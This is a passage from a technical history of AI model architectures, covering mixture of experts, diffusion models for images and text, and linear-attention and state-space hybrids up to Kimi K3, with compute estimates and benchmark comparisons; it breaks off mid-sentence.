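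Fedus and colleagues suggested training a small dense model to imitate the large sparse one, but the small model kept only about 30% of the improvement in quality. Heavy traffic turned out to be a better solution, because with enough users a company can spread the experts over many chips and keep all of them busy. DeepSeek's smallest unit for generating text has 320 chips, each holding one expert per layer. The company also makes spare copies of the busiest experts and periodically updates which ones it copies, for example every ten minutes. This solves the problem only for services with many users, and someone running the model alone still has to pay for all the memory.

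**Weak fine-tuning results.** Better text prediction didn't always lead to better results on specific tasks. Switch-XXL predicted text better than T5-11B but scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, against 89.3 for T5. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Switch-XXL, which had trained on only about half as much text, and it did better than T5 on factual questions. Overfitting was one cause, because sparse models have far more parameters to fit to a small dataset. Fedus and colleagues reduced overfitting in their smaller models by randomly switching off more units inside the experts than elsewhere.

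The 2022 Google group then got the best fine-tuning results at the time on SuperGLUE and several other tests, using a sparse model with 269 billion parameters. The problem had also become less important, because models such as GPT-3 and GLaM could do tasks from examples in the prompt.

Developers also had less reason to solve these problems while dense models kept improving, and a laboratory that could afford a larger dense model could avoid all of them. Fedus and colleagues gave the continued improvement of dense models as one reason few people used sparse models, and attributed part of dense models' success to Hooker's hardware lottery. Mixture of experts became more attractive as training and serving costs grew, and developers could later lower the risk by "upcycling", or starting from a dense model they had already trained.

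### Dating the lag

| | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|
| Paper date | 1991 (2017 for routing that skips most experts) |
| Parity date | January 2017 (translation) |
| Frontier date | December 2021 (GLaM) |
| Adoption date | About 2025 |
| Lag | 30 years (4 years 11 months from 2017) |

Developers now use mixture-of-experts models because they save computation. The 1991 paper's design has a router and experts but doesn't save any computation, so the later paper's date is more informative about engineering delays. Counting from 1991 follows the rule used for convolutional networks, which are dated from the neocognitron even though it also lacked something essential.

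Two earlier runs came close to frontier scale. The 2017 translation model trained for six days on 64 GPUs. At the speeds that Shazeer and colleagues measured for their language models, this is 2.5 to 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, within a factor of ten of Google's published 2016 run. It was close to the frontier only if we exclude the far larger production models that Google was training by then. GShard used roughly 1.8 × 10²² FLOP if its chips averaged half their peak speed. That was more than half of T5-11B's compute, but GPT-3, published a month earlier, had raised the frontier tenfold, to about 17 times GShard's compute.

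Counting only the largest training run in the world at the time gives a later date. If reports about its design are right, GPT-4 met this stricter standard in March 2023, six years after the 2017 paper. Wider adoption took longer. Meta trained Llama 3.1 as a dense model in 2024, partly to keep training simple and stable, and switched to mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025.

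## Diffusion models: from a 2015 paper to image, video and text generation

Diffusion is a way of training a network to remove noise from data, and of generating new data by running that network many times. It works with different network architectures. The 2015 paper used small fully connected networks, the image generators of 2020 to 2022 used mostly convolutional ones, and recent video generators use transformers. Although diffusion is not itself an architecture, it is included in this history because it competed with older designs for the same training budgets. Image diffusion models reached frontier scale six years and nine months after the 2015 paper, but only 18 months after the 2020 paper that made the method work well. No diffusion model that writes text is publicly known to have been trained at frontier scale.

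### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts with a real picture x₀, stored as a list of colour values. The forward process mixes in a little random noise at each of many steps:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · noise

The small number βₜ sets how much noise step t adds. The software doesn't have to work through the steps in order, because many small doses of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise add up to one large dose. It can jump from the clean picture to any step:

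xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ is the product of all the (1 − β) factors up to step t. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) used 1,000 steps, with β rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. At step 500, this schedule multiplies the picture by about 0.28 and the noise by 0.96. At step 1,000, it multiplies the picture by about 0.006, so almost only noise remains.

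For each training example, the software picks a picture, a step and some noise at random. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and has to predict the noise:

loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

This is the squared difference between the real noise ε and the network's guess ε_θ. To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and repeats the learned reverse step from t = 1,000 down to 1:

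xₜ₋₁ = (xₜ − βₜ / √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t)) / √(1 − βₜ) + σₜ · z

Each step subtracts part of the predicted noise and rescales the result. Every step but the last then adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by a fixed σₜ. Training on one example takes a single forward and backward pass, as in other networks, but generating one picture takes 1,000 forward passes.

### The quiet years, 2015 to 2020

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues took the idea from statistical physics in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). If each noising step is small enough, the reverse step has the same mathematical form, so the network only has to learn its mean and spread. They tested the method on a two-dimensional spiral, short binary sequences, handwritten digits, and small photographs and textures.

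The early samples gave other researchers little reason to take up the approach. Five years later, Ho and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality samples. The 2015 model was also behind on a measure it was designed to do well on, the number of bits needed to encode each colour value in the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 benchmark. It needed at most 5.40 bits, while a 2016 network that predicted pixels one at a time needed 3.03.

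Diffusion also had strong rivals, including generative adversarial networks (GANs), which date from 2014. In a GAN, a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. The generator makes a picture in one pass, and by 2018 the best GANs could produce convincing photographs in a thousand categories. Few people worked on diffusion in the meantime. Ho and colleagues' comparison includes only one earlier diffusion model, the 2015 original.

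Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford reached nearly the same method by a different route. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019), they trained a network to estimate the "score", the direction in which a small change makes a picture more probable. A generator can then start from noise and keep moving in that direction. The estimate is unreliable far from any real picture, where there are no training examples, so they added noise of several strengths to the data to fill the gaps. Their model's CIFAR-10 pictures scored 25.32 on Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which uses an image classifier to compare the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower is better, and GANs had already scored lower.

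Ho and colleagues showed that the two methods are equivalent if the network predicts noise, because the score is the predicted noise, rescaled and with its sign reversed. Their CIFAR-10 model reached an FID of 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 of the best comparable GAN in their table. Most of the improvement came from the loss, since the same network had a much worse FID of 13.51 when trained with the loss that the theory prescribes. The simple loss above gives less weight to nearly clean pictures, so the network concentrates on the harder, noisier ones.

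A lack of compute did not hold diffusion back. The CIFAR-10 model trained in 10.6 hours on a Google TPU machine that Ho and colleagues compare to eight V100 GPUs, about an eighth of the time the larger 2017 transformer took on eight older chips. Their network was a U-Net, a convolutional design from 2015 that shrinks a picture and enlarges it again, with some self-attention in the middle. Most of these parts were available years before anyone combined them with a suitable loss.

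Generation was still slow. The same machine took 300 seconds to make 128 pictures of 256 × 256 pixels. Quality on larger pictures also still lagged, with an FID of 19.75 on photographs of cats, against 6.93 for a leading GAN.

### Beating GANs and reaching the public

Two OpenAI researchers, Dhariwal and Nichol, closed the gap with GANs the next year in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). They suspected that GANs led partly because researchers had refined their networks for years, and partly because GANs could trade variety for realism. They improved the U-Net, mainly with more attention, and then added classifier guidance. A separate classifier, trained on noisy images, computes how to change the image to look more like the requested category, and each reverse step moves the image a little in that direction.

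| ImageNet picture size | Best diffusion FID with guidance alone | BigGAN-deep (a leading GAN) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 2.97 | 6.02 |
| 256 × 256 | 4.59 | 6.95 |
| 512 × 512 | 7.72 | 8.43 |

Without guidance, the 256-pixel model had an FID of 10.94, worse than BigGAN-deep's. Guidance made its pictures less varied, but they were still much more varied than BigGAN-deep's. Dhariwal and Nichol also cut generation from 250 steps to 25 and still beat BigGAN-deep at 256 pixels, with an FID of 5.44. Their method needed labelled pictures, which ruled out prompts in ordinary language. Classifier-free guidance, which Google researchers introduced later in 2021, removed this limit. The network predicts the noise with and without the prompt, and the software exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

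OpenAI's GLIDE used this method in December 2021 to generate images from text. It had 3.5 billion parameters and scored an FID of 12.24 on a standard set of captioned photographs, against about 28 for DALL-E, a 12-billion-parameter transformer that OpenAI had published in January. DALL-E generated an image as a sequence of tokens, the way a language model generates text. DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, generated images with a diffusion model similar to GLIDE and scored 10.39.

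Stable Diffusion, which followed in August 2022, could run on a home computer because it applied diffusion to a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels. Researchers in Munich and at the company Runway had developed this approach. A separate network turns the 786,432 colour values of a 512 × 512 picture into 16,384 numbers, diffusion works on those, and the same network turns the result back into pixels. The model card reports 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. If the chips ran at about 30% of their peak speed, that is roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP.

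It is less clear whether diffusion was the better method or just the one that more developers backed. In mid-2022 Google published a diffusion model, Imagen, and a token-by-token transformer, Parti, within about a month of each other. They scored almost the same on FID, a measure of image quality, at 7.27 and 7.23. OpenAI went back to generating pictures token by token in 2025, when it built image generation into GPT-4o.

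### The diffusion transformer

By late 2022, the U-Net was the main part of image generators that transformers had not replaced. That December, William Peebles and Saining Xie introduced the diffusion transformer (DiT) in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*. DiT is essentially a Vision Transformer that works on compressed images. The denoising step number and image category control how each layer rescales its values. These controls start at zero, so each layer initially passes its input through unchanged, which improved training.

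Their largest model, DiT-XL/2, had 675 million parameters and reached an FID of 2.27 on 256-pixel ImageNet, compared with 3.94 for the best model in Dhariwal and Nichol's paper. DiT-XL/2 needed about a tenth as much arithmetic per pass as that model, mostly because it worked on compressed images. Quality improved steadily with more arithmetic per pass, whether that came from a larger network or smaller patches. This gave developers the same kind of reason to build bigger models that scaling laws had given OpenAI for GPT-3.

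Peebles then helped lead the development of Sora, the video generator that OpenAI announced in February 2024. Sora compresses a video and cuts the result into patches, each covering an area of the picture over a stretch of time. OpenAI didn't publish Sora's size or training compute, but it showed how samples improved at 4 and 32 times a base level of compute. Meta's Movie Gen (October 2024), Tencent's HunyuanVideo and Alibaba's Wan 2.1 also use transformers, trained with diffusion or a closely related method called flow matching.

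The table compares these runs with the largest language model known at the time. For the 2020 model, it assumes that the chips averaged half their peak speed.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Largest language model (FLOP) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (bedroom pictures) | June 2020 | about 2 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | about 1,500-fold |
| Dhariwal and Nichol (256 pixels) | May 2021 | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ (GPT-3) | about 90-fold |
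| GLIDE | December 2021 | about 4 × 10²² | 8.6 × 10²³ (Megatron-Turing NLG) | about 20-fold |
| Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | about 5 × 10²² | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (Minerva) | about 50-fold |
| DiT-XL/2 | December 2022 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2.7 × 10²⁴ (Minerva) | about 2,000-fold |
| Sora | February 2024 | 1–3 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 2- to 5-fold |

The Sora figure is an estimate by the investment firm Factorial Funds, which scaled up the published DiT results using guesses about Sora's size and data. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Meta's chip counts are more reliable, but they only show how much hardware it had available. Meta trained Movie Gen on up to 6,144 H100 chips, and Llama 3.1-405B, from three months earlier, on up to 16,000.

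### Diffusion for text

A little noise turns a pixel into a slightly different colour, but there is no slightly different version of a word. Early text models added noise to word vectors instead. The cleaned-up vectors often fell between real words, and rounding to the nearest one gave incoherent text, according to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026). Newer models corrupt the words themselves, either by hiding some of them or by swapping them for random ones. The usual training loss for the hiding method is:

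loss = −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | partly hidden text)

Here t is the share of words hidden, and the sum covers only those words. Unlike BERT, a diffusion model learns to fill in text with any share of its words hidden, from a few to all. It can then write text from scratch, usually by filling in its highest-probability predictions first.

Diffusion is attractive for text generation because it can be faster. An ordinary language model runs once for every token it writes, and when it serves a single user, the chip spends most of that time fetching weights from memory. A diffusion model works on many tokens in each pass, so the chip does more arithmetic each time it fetches the weights. The advantage is smaller for a busy service, which can already keep its chips occupied by handling many users at once.

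LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group, was the first well-known diffusion language model of this size. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025) compares it with ordinary models that the team trained on the same data, and finds that the two kinds perform about equally overall on six tasks as compute grows. The one-billion-parameter versions had identical designs and settings, but the larger pairs differed somewhat in size because the team had limited resources. The team did not fit scaling curves because of outliers, so the results are evidence of rough parity but do not measure the gap.

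*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reached 100 billion parameters ten months later by converting an existing language model instead of training a new one. Google made DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, the same way, starting from a Gemma 4 mixture-of-experts model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active. The conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as the original model's training. DiffusionGemma refines blocks of 256 tokens in about 12 passes on average, or around 20 tokens per pass. Methods that speed up ordinary models by guessing several tokens ahead produce three to six per pass.

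O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, announced speeds up to four times higher, but The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that the model scored below the same-size Gemma 4 on every quality test in Google's own comparison. One likely cause, according to the technical report, is that the model chooses each token in a pass without seeing its choices for the others, which can produce clashing words.

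| Model | Released | Tokens per second | Quality against ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Diffusion (Google) | May 2025 | 1,479 | on par with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite |
| Mercury 2 (Inception) | early 2026 | 1,009 | below Gemini 3 Flash on five of six tests |
| DiffusionGemma (Google) | June 2026 | 1,107 | below same-size Gemma 4 (303 tokens per second) |
| Mercury 3 (Inception) | October 2026 | 1,068 | on par with or better than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 |

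The developers reported these speeds themselves and used different chips, so the figures show only that all four models run at over 1,000 tokens a second. Inception, a start-up that Ermon runs, has gone furthest commercially. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reproduces the company's comparison, in which Mercury 2 took 1.7 seconds to answer and Gemini 3 Flash took 14.4. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* described the later model as, to the company's knowledge, the largest diffusion language model ever trained.

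Inception reports in *Diffusion at Scale* that Mercury 3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as the first Mercury, and that the scaling laws for ordinary language models also hold for diffusion. These are the company's claims about its own product, and it compared Mercury 3 only with small, fast models. Mercury 3 may be competitive with those, but Inception has not shown that diffusion can match the largest models.

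### The cost of training text diffusion from scratch

Developers convert existing models partly because training from scratch looks expensive. A 2025 study found that a diffusion language model needed about 16 times as much compute as an ordinary one to predict text equally well. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained about 1,700 models to check this and got 17.8 with the older method, but much less with current practice:

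| Change | Compute needed, relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Older method | 17.8 times |
| Score the model in the order it really fills in words | 12.8 times |
| Also write in blocks of 32 tokens, from left to right | 9.6 times |
| Also use separate layers for finished and noisy text | 7.8 times |
| Same, with blocks of 4 tokens | 3.0 times |

The first reduction did not change the models. The older score averages over random orders, which a real system never uses. The last reduction uses smaller blocks, which give up much of the parallel work that makes diffusion fast.

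Wang and colleagues fitted their curves on runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, far below commercial scale, and the lines for diffusion and ordinary models are nearly parallel. If the lines are extended to 10²⁵ FLOP, the 32-token version would still need about seven times as much compute as an ordinary model. Extrapolating that far is uncertain, but if the estimate is roughly right, a laboratory would have to value speed very highly to train its largest model this way.

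### Dating the lags

| | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Paper date | 2015 (2020 for the form that worked) | 2021 for methods that corrupt words |
| Parity date | 2020 on small pictures, 2021 on ImageNet | 2025, against small models |
| Frontier date | December 2021 (GLIDE) | none known |
| Adoption date | about 2022 | none |
| Lag | 6 years 9 months (18 months from 2020) | 5 years or more |

The image dates use the largest image generators as the frontier. By the usual counting rule, DALL-E took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and OpenAI reported that GLIDE used roughly the same amount. Dhariwal and Nichol's 256-pixel model used about a twelfth of that, just short of frontier scale. Their 512-pixel model needed nearly twice as much computation per image, so if they trained it for as long, diffusion reached frontier scale in May 2021. The text date is also debatable, because the 2015 paper had already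 applied a form of diffusion to binary sequences.

LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, which comes to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra had used about 450 times as much compute over a year earlier. DiffusionGemma was not frontier-scale, even counting its parent model's training. The parent has 3.8 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 2,200 trillion training tokens to come within a factor of ten of Grok 4's training compute. That is 150 times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3 used.

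Frontier-scale training is harder to rule out for Mercury 3, because Inception has published neither the model's size nor its training compute. The increase in parameters is weaker evidence than the company's funding, since Mercury 3 may be a mixture-of-experts model. Inception raised $50 million in November 2025, while a run within a factor of ten of Grok 4's training compute would take about 15 times DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours, or roughly $80 million at $2 an hour. That makes a frontier-scale run unlikely but not impossible, because newer chips would lower the cost and Inception may have raised more since.

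## State-space models and linear attention: from S4 and Mamba to hybrid frontier models

Linear attention and state-space models have come much closer to frontier scale than any text diffusion model. These closely related designs replace the transformer's growing store of past tokens with a fixed-size memory. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers. The modern form of linear attention dates from June 2020, six years before K3. By the factor-of-ten rule, K3 probably wasn't frontier-scale, but an earlier model of the same mixed type, AI21's Jamba 1.5 Large, may have been.

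### Linear attention

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every earlier token because the next query may match any of them, so the memory it uses and the computation for each new token both grow with the length of the text.

Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues avoided this in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020). In full attention, the softmax ties each token's weight to the scores of all the others. Their weight was in essence just the query multiplied by the key, which makes it possible to rearrange the sum over past tokens:

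Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢᵀ = qᵀ · (Σᵢ kᵢvᵢᵀ)

Here kᵢvᵢᵀ is a grid holding every entry of the key multiplied by every entry of the value. The sum in brackets doesn't involve the query, so the model can add each token's grid to a running total S as the token arrives:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

Linear attention reads the memory by multiplying the query by S. The 2020 version also made the queries and keys positive and rescaled the result. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each S in K3 is a 128 × 128 grid, or 16,384 numbers, regardless of the text's length.

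Adding is a poor way to update a memory. Suppose a program sets x = 5, then y = 3, then x = 7. If the key for x is (1, 0), the key for y is (0, 1), and each value is a single number, then S is a pair of numbers.

| Token | Memory with plain linear attention | Memory with the delta rule |
|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| y = 3 | (5, 3) | (5, 3) |
| x = 7 | (12, 3) | (7, 3) |

Plain linear attention adds the new value to the old one, so a query for x returns 12. The delta rule, which Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied to linear attention in 2021, first reads what the memory already holds for the key, which is 5. It then writes only the difference, 2:

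Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ · kₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

The number βₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to apply, and in the example it is 1. A network with this rule is a DeltaNet. The 2021 version processed training text one token at a time, which made it slow on GPUs. Songlin Yang and colleagues worked out a parallel training method in 2024. Later that year, Yang and two Nvidia researchers added a forget gate, like the LSTM's, that scales down the whole memory by some fraction at each token. They named the result Gated DeltaNet.

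### S4 and Mamba

State-space models reached a similar place from control theory. Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré at Stanford published S4 in October 2021. It uses the recurrence

hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ
yₜ = C·hₜ

where x is the input, h the memory and y the output. This is the simple recurrent network from the 1990s without the tanh function, and leaving out that function makes parallel training possible. An input from i steps back always contributes C·Aⁱ·B times its value, so the software can work out those multipliers once and apply them to the whole sequence as a single long convolution. S4 also started A from a matrix designed to keep a compressed history of the input. It was the first model to solve Path-X, a test in which a network reads a picture as a line of 16,384 pixels and decides whether a path joins two dots.

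For language, S4 has the drawback that A and B are the same for every token, so a phone number fades as fast as a filler word. Gu and Tri Dao fixed this in Mamba (December 2023), which calculates the update from the current token. In simplified form, each entry of the memory follows

hₜ = gₜ·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − gₜ)·uₜ

where uₜ is the new content and gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. If gₜ is 0.99, the token barely changes the memory. If it is 0.1, the token replaces most of it.

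An LSTM has gates too, but they depend on its previous state, so it can't calculate step 500 before step 499. Mamba's gates depend only on the input, so neighbouring updates can be merged. Multiplying by g₁ and adding c₁, then multiplying by g₂ and adding c₂, is the same as multiplying by g₁g₂ and adding g₂c₁ + c₂. Chips can merge all the neighbouring pairs at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, covering 1,024 tokens in ten rounds.

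Gu and Dao reported that their largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched transformers twice its size. It trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced the same week, used about 10,000 times as much compute.

### The recall problem

The delta rule no longer works perfectly when keys overlap. Suppose the program from the example now sets z = 1, and the key for z is (0.6, 0.8). The memory holds (7, 3), so it returns 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 3 = 6.6 for this key. The delta rule multiplies the difference, 1 − 6.6 = −5.6, by the key and adds the result to the memory, which becomes (3.64, −1.48). A query for z now correctly returns 1, but a query for x returns 3.64 instead of 7.

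A memory with 128 slots can hold only 128 unrelated facts exactly. Large models have many such memories, but their total capacity stays fixed as the text grows. Pure recurrent models are therefore weak at copying long passages and looking up exact details, as several groups showed in 2024.

A few full-attention layers mostly solve this, and models that mix layers in this way are called hybrids. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models and found that a hybrid with full attention in a small share of its layers and Mamba-2 (Mamba's successor) in the rest beat an ordinary transformer on all twelve of their tests.

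Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied how the two kinds of layer divide the work in hybrids. They gave models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, cutting the network off before its 20th layer, a full-attention layer, left accuracy at chance, however many linear-attention layers remained. Including that layer restored most of the ability. When the researchers copied the output of the linear-attention layers just before layer 20 from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model answered the wrong question in at least 97% of cases. The linear-attention layers had prepared the query that the full-attention layer used for the lookup. The test is artificial, with only eight pairs, but it explains why a small number of full-attention layers can be enough.

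### Hybrids grow, and MiniMax turns back

AI21 Labs released Jamba in March 2024 with 52 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. One layer in eight used full attention and the rest used Mamba. AI21 reported that Jamba performed about as well as Mixtral 8x7B while handling much longer texts. Jamba 1.5 Large followed in August with 398 billion parameters, 94 billion of them active.

In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released MiniMax-01, a model with 456 billion parameters, 46 billion of them active. It used a form of linear attention in seven of every eight attention layers and accepted up to four million tokens. MiniMax built a reasoning model, M1, from it that June.

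MiniMax then returned to full attention, using it in every layer of its M2 model, released in October 2025. The company's pretraining team explained in a blog post that small hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but that the larger model was clearly weaker on complex, multi-step reasoning. The team discovered this only after paying for the large run. It also found that the software for linear attention was much less mature, so it did not always get the theoretical savings in practice. The team still expected efficient attention to become the better choice eventually, as texts get longer and chips improve more slowly.

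This is the strongest evidence against hybrids from a company that had trained one at scale. It is also evidence about one recipe. MiniMax's linear layers didn't use the delta rule, and only one layer in eight had full attention. Other developers had by then settled on different mixtures:

- Nvidia's Nemotron-H (2025) has 56 billion parameters and combines 54 Mamba-2 layers with 10 full-attention layers. Nvidia trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The company then moved to mixture of experts with Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 32 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active.
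- Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) has 80 billion parameters, with 3 billion active. It follows three Gated DeltaNet layers with one full-attention layer. Alibaba kept the ratio for Qwen3.5 in 2026, whose largest open version has 397 billion parameters.
- IBM's small Granite 4.0 hybrids use full attention in only 4 of 40 layers.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the hybrid design as increasingly common in modern language models. Its popularity doesn't show that the design is better, because these models also differ from their predecessors in data, size and training method.

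*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. The Allen Institute for AI had already trained Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters. The team then trained a hybrid of almost the same size, with nearly the same settings, on up to 6 trillion tokens, replacing three-quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with 49% fewer. These are compute-equivalent gains of about 1.5× on loss and 2× on MMLU.

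Merrill and colleagues argue that the gain comes from what each type of layer can compute. Recurrent layers can track a state through many sequential changes, such as the value of a variable as a program runs, which transformers of limited depth cannot do reliably. Attention layers can look up information from earlier in the input. The team proved that a hybrid can solve some code-related problems that neither type of layer can solve alone.

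The baseline was a little weak, however. The layers the team replaced used sliding-window attention, which sees only the most recent 4,096 tokens, so the hybrid did not have to beat a model with full attention in every layer. At the end of pretraining, the hybrid was 2.5 points worse than Olmo 3 on code and 2.3 points worse on general questions, but it overtook Olmo 3 on both after a further stage of training. On a long-text test with 64,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The hybrid scored only 76.9 when it was extended to long texts with the same method as Olmo 3, so more than half of the gap came from the different extension method.

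### Kimi Linear

Moonshot published Kimi Linear in the same week that MiniMax released M2. Kimi Linear has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and the company built it to test a new layer, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), before using it in a large model. KDA changes the forget gate of Gated DeltaNet so that each of the memory's 128 rows fades at its own rate, set partly by the current token, rather than all rows fading at the same rate. One row can then hold a name for an entire document while another empties within a few tokens.

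According to codepointer, Moonshot compared the gates on three artificial tasks that require a model to drop stored items at the right moment, such as recalling the value for one of many keys. KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every training length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, which has no delta rule, scored zero on all three tasks by 1,024 tokens. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from another developer, reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in ordinary language models of 5–15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points.

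Moonshot also claimed that Kimi Linear was the first linear-attention design to beat full attention in fair comparisons, including on short texts. Its scaling experiments showed a modest advantage of about 1.16 times the compute efficiency. The bigger attraction was speed. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Kimi Linear generated text up to six times faster at inputs of a million tokens and used up to 75% less memory.

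### Kimi K3

Kimi K2 used full attention in every layer. K3 came a year later, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Its model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 layers of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a compressed form of full attention. The layers come in groups of three KDA layers and one full-attention layer, with an extra full-attention layer at the end of the network.

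K3 has no separate position code. Older entries in the KDA memories fade, so the memories carry information about token order, and Moonshot doesn't need to adjust a position code to handle longer texts.

The saving in memory is large but limited by the 24 layers that still keep a store. Each of them holds 1,152 bytes per token, by codepointer's calculation, while all the KDA layers together take a fixed 222 megabytes or so. For a text that fills K3's window of about a million tokens:

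- 93 layers of latent attention: 93 × 1,152 bytes × 1.05 million ≈ 112 gigabytes
- K3's mixture: 24 × 1,152 bytes × 1.05 million + 0.2 gigabytes ≈ 29 gigabytes

The ratio cannot exceed 93/24, or about 3.9. Below roughly 2,900 tokens, K3 uses more memory than the all-attention version would, because it has to set aside the KDA memories from the first token.

Making KDA run fast took separate work. Nvidia's H100 chip does about 990 trillion operations a second in its matrix-multiplication units and about 67 trillion in its general-purpose cores, and updating the memory one token at a time uses only the slower cores. Moonshot's software processes 16 tokens as a block, which turns the work into matrix multiplication but requires dividing by the total fading within the block. In Kimi Linear a gate could fall almost to zero, which made the result too big for the chip's 16-bit number format. Diogenes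 and Oratis explain in their study notes, *Kimi K3*, that part of the calculation therefore had to take a slower route. K3 makes a small change to one formula so that no gate can fall below e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. Over 16 tokens the division then gives at most e⁸⁰, or about 6 × 10³⁴, which fits, so the whole calculation runs on the fast units.

The model was also harder to serve. When many requests begin with the same text, a service running a transformer can reuse the stored keys and values for all the text they share. A KDA memory blends everything it has read, so the service has to save copies of it at chosen points. Moonshot wrote in its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026) that KDA "poses new challenges" for this kind of reuse and that it had written new software to handle it. MiniMax had complained about similar obstacles, but Moonshot decided that overcoming them was worth the engineering.

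Moonshot claims that K3 improves on K2's "overall scaling efficiency", meaning how much better the model gets for a given amount of compute, by about 2.5 times. That figure includes every change, among them the sparser mixture of experts, better training data and Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw directly on the outputs of much earlier layers. If KDA contributed the 1.16 times measured in Kimi Linear, and Attention Residuals the 1.25 times that Moonshot reported for them separately, the two together account for about 1.45 times. The other changes would have to contribute the remaining factor of 1.7. Gains measured on smaller models don't always multiply neatly, but most of the improvement probably didn't come from linear attention. Nobody outside Moonshot can check, because it has not published a version of K3 with full attention throughout.

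K3 was close to the best closed models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, gave it 57.1 on its index in July 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 59.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9. The next-best open-weight model scored 51.1. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat both closed models on a test of reasoning over long documents (74.7, against 70.0 and 73.7) but scored well below them on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems (23.4, against 28.6 and 32.3). Moonshot concedes a "noticeable gap" in user experience. Still, K3 was much stronger than one would have expected from MiniMax's experience.

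It is less certain that K3 uses its whole window well. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) point out that Moonshot reported benchmark scores at a million tokens but not measurements of where the model's attention goes. Transformers often waste much of their attention on the first token, and tend to use the beginning and end of a long text better than the middle. Rizwan and colleagues' own experiments used models with about a million parameters, too small to settle the question for K3. Moonshot did report one mildly reassuring result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. K3 scored 90.4 when it kept up to a million tokens of its work in view, and 91.2 when the software condensed the history every 300,000 tokens.

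### Whether any hybrid was frontier-scale

Neither Moonshot's announcement nor the model card gives the number of training tokens, so K3's training compute has to be a conditional estimate. The number of active parameters is solid. Rots (2026), in a code project also titled *Kimi K3*, rebuilt the design from Moonshot's technical report and got 104.1 billion. If Moonshot used as many tokens as it did for K2, 15.5 trillion:

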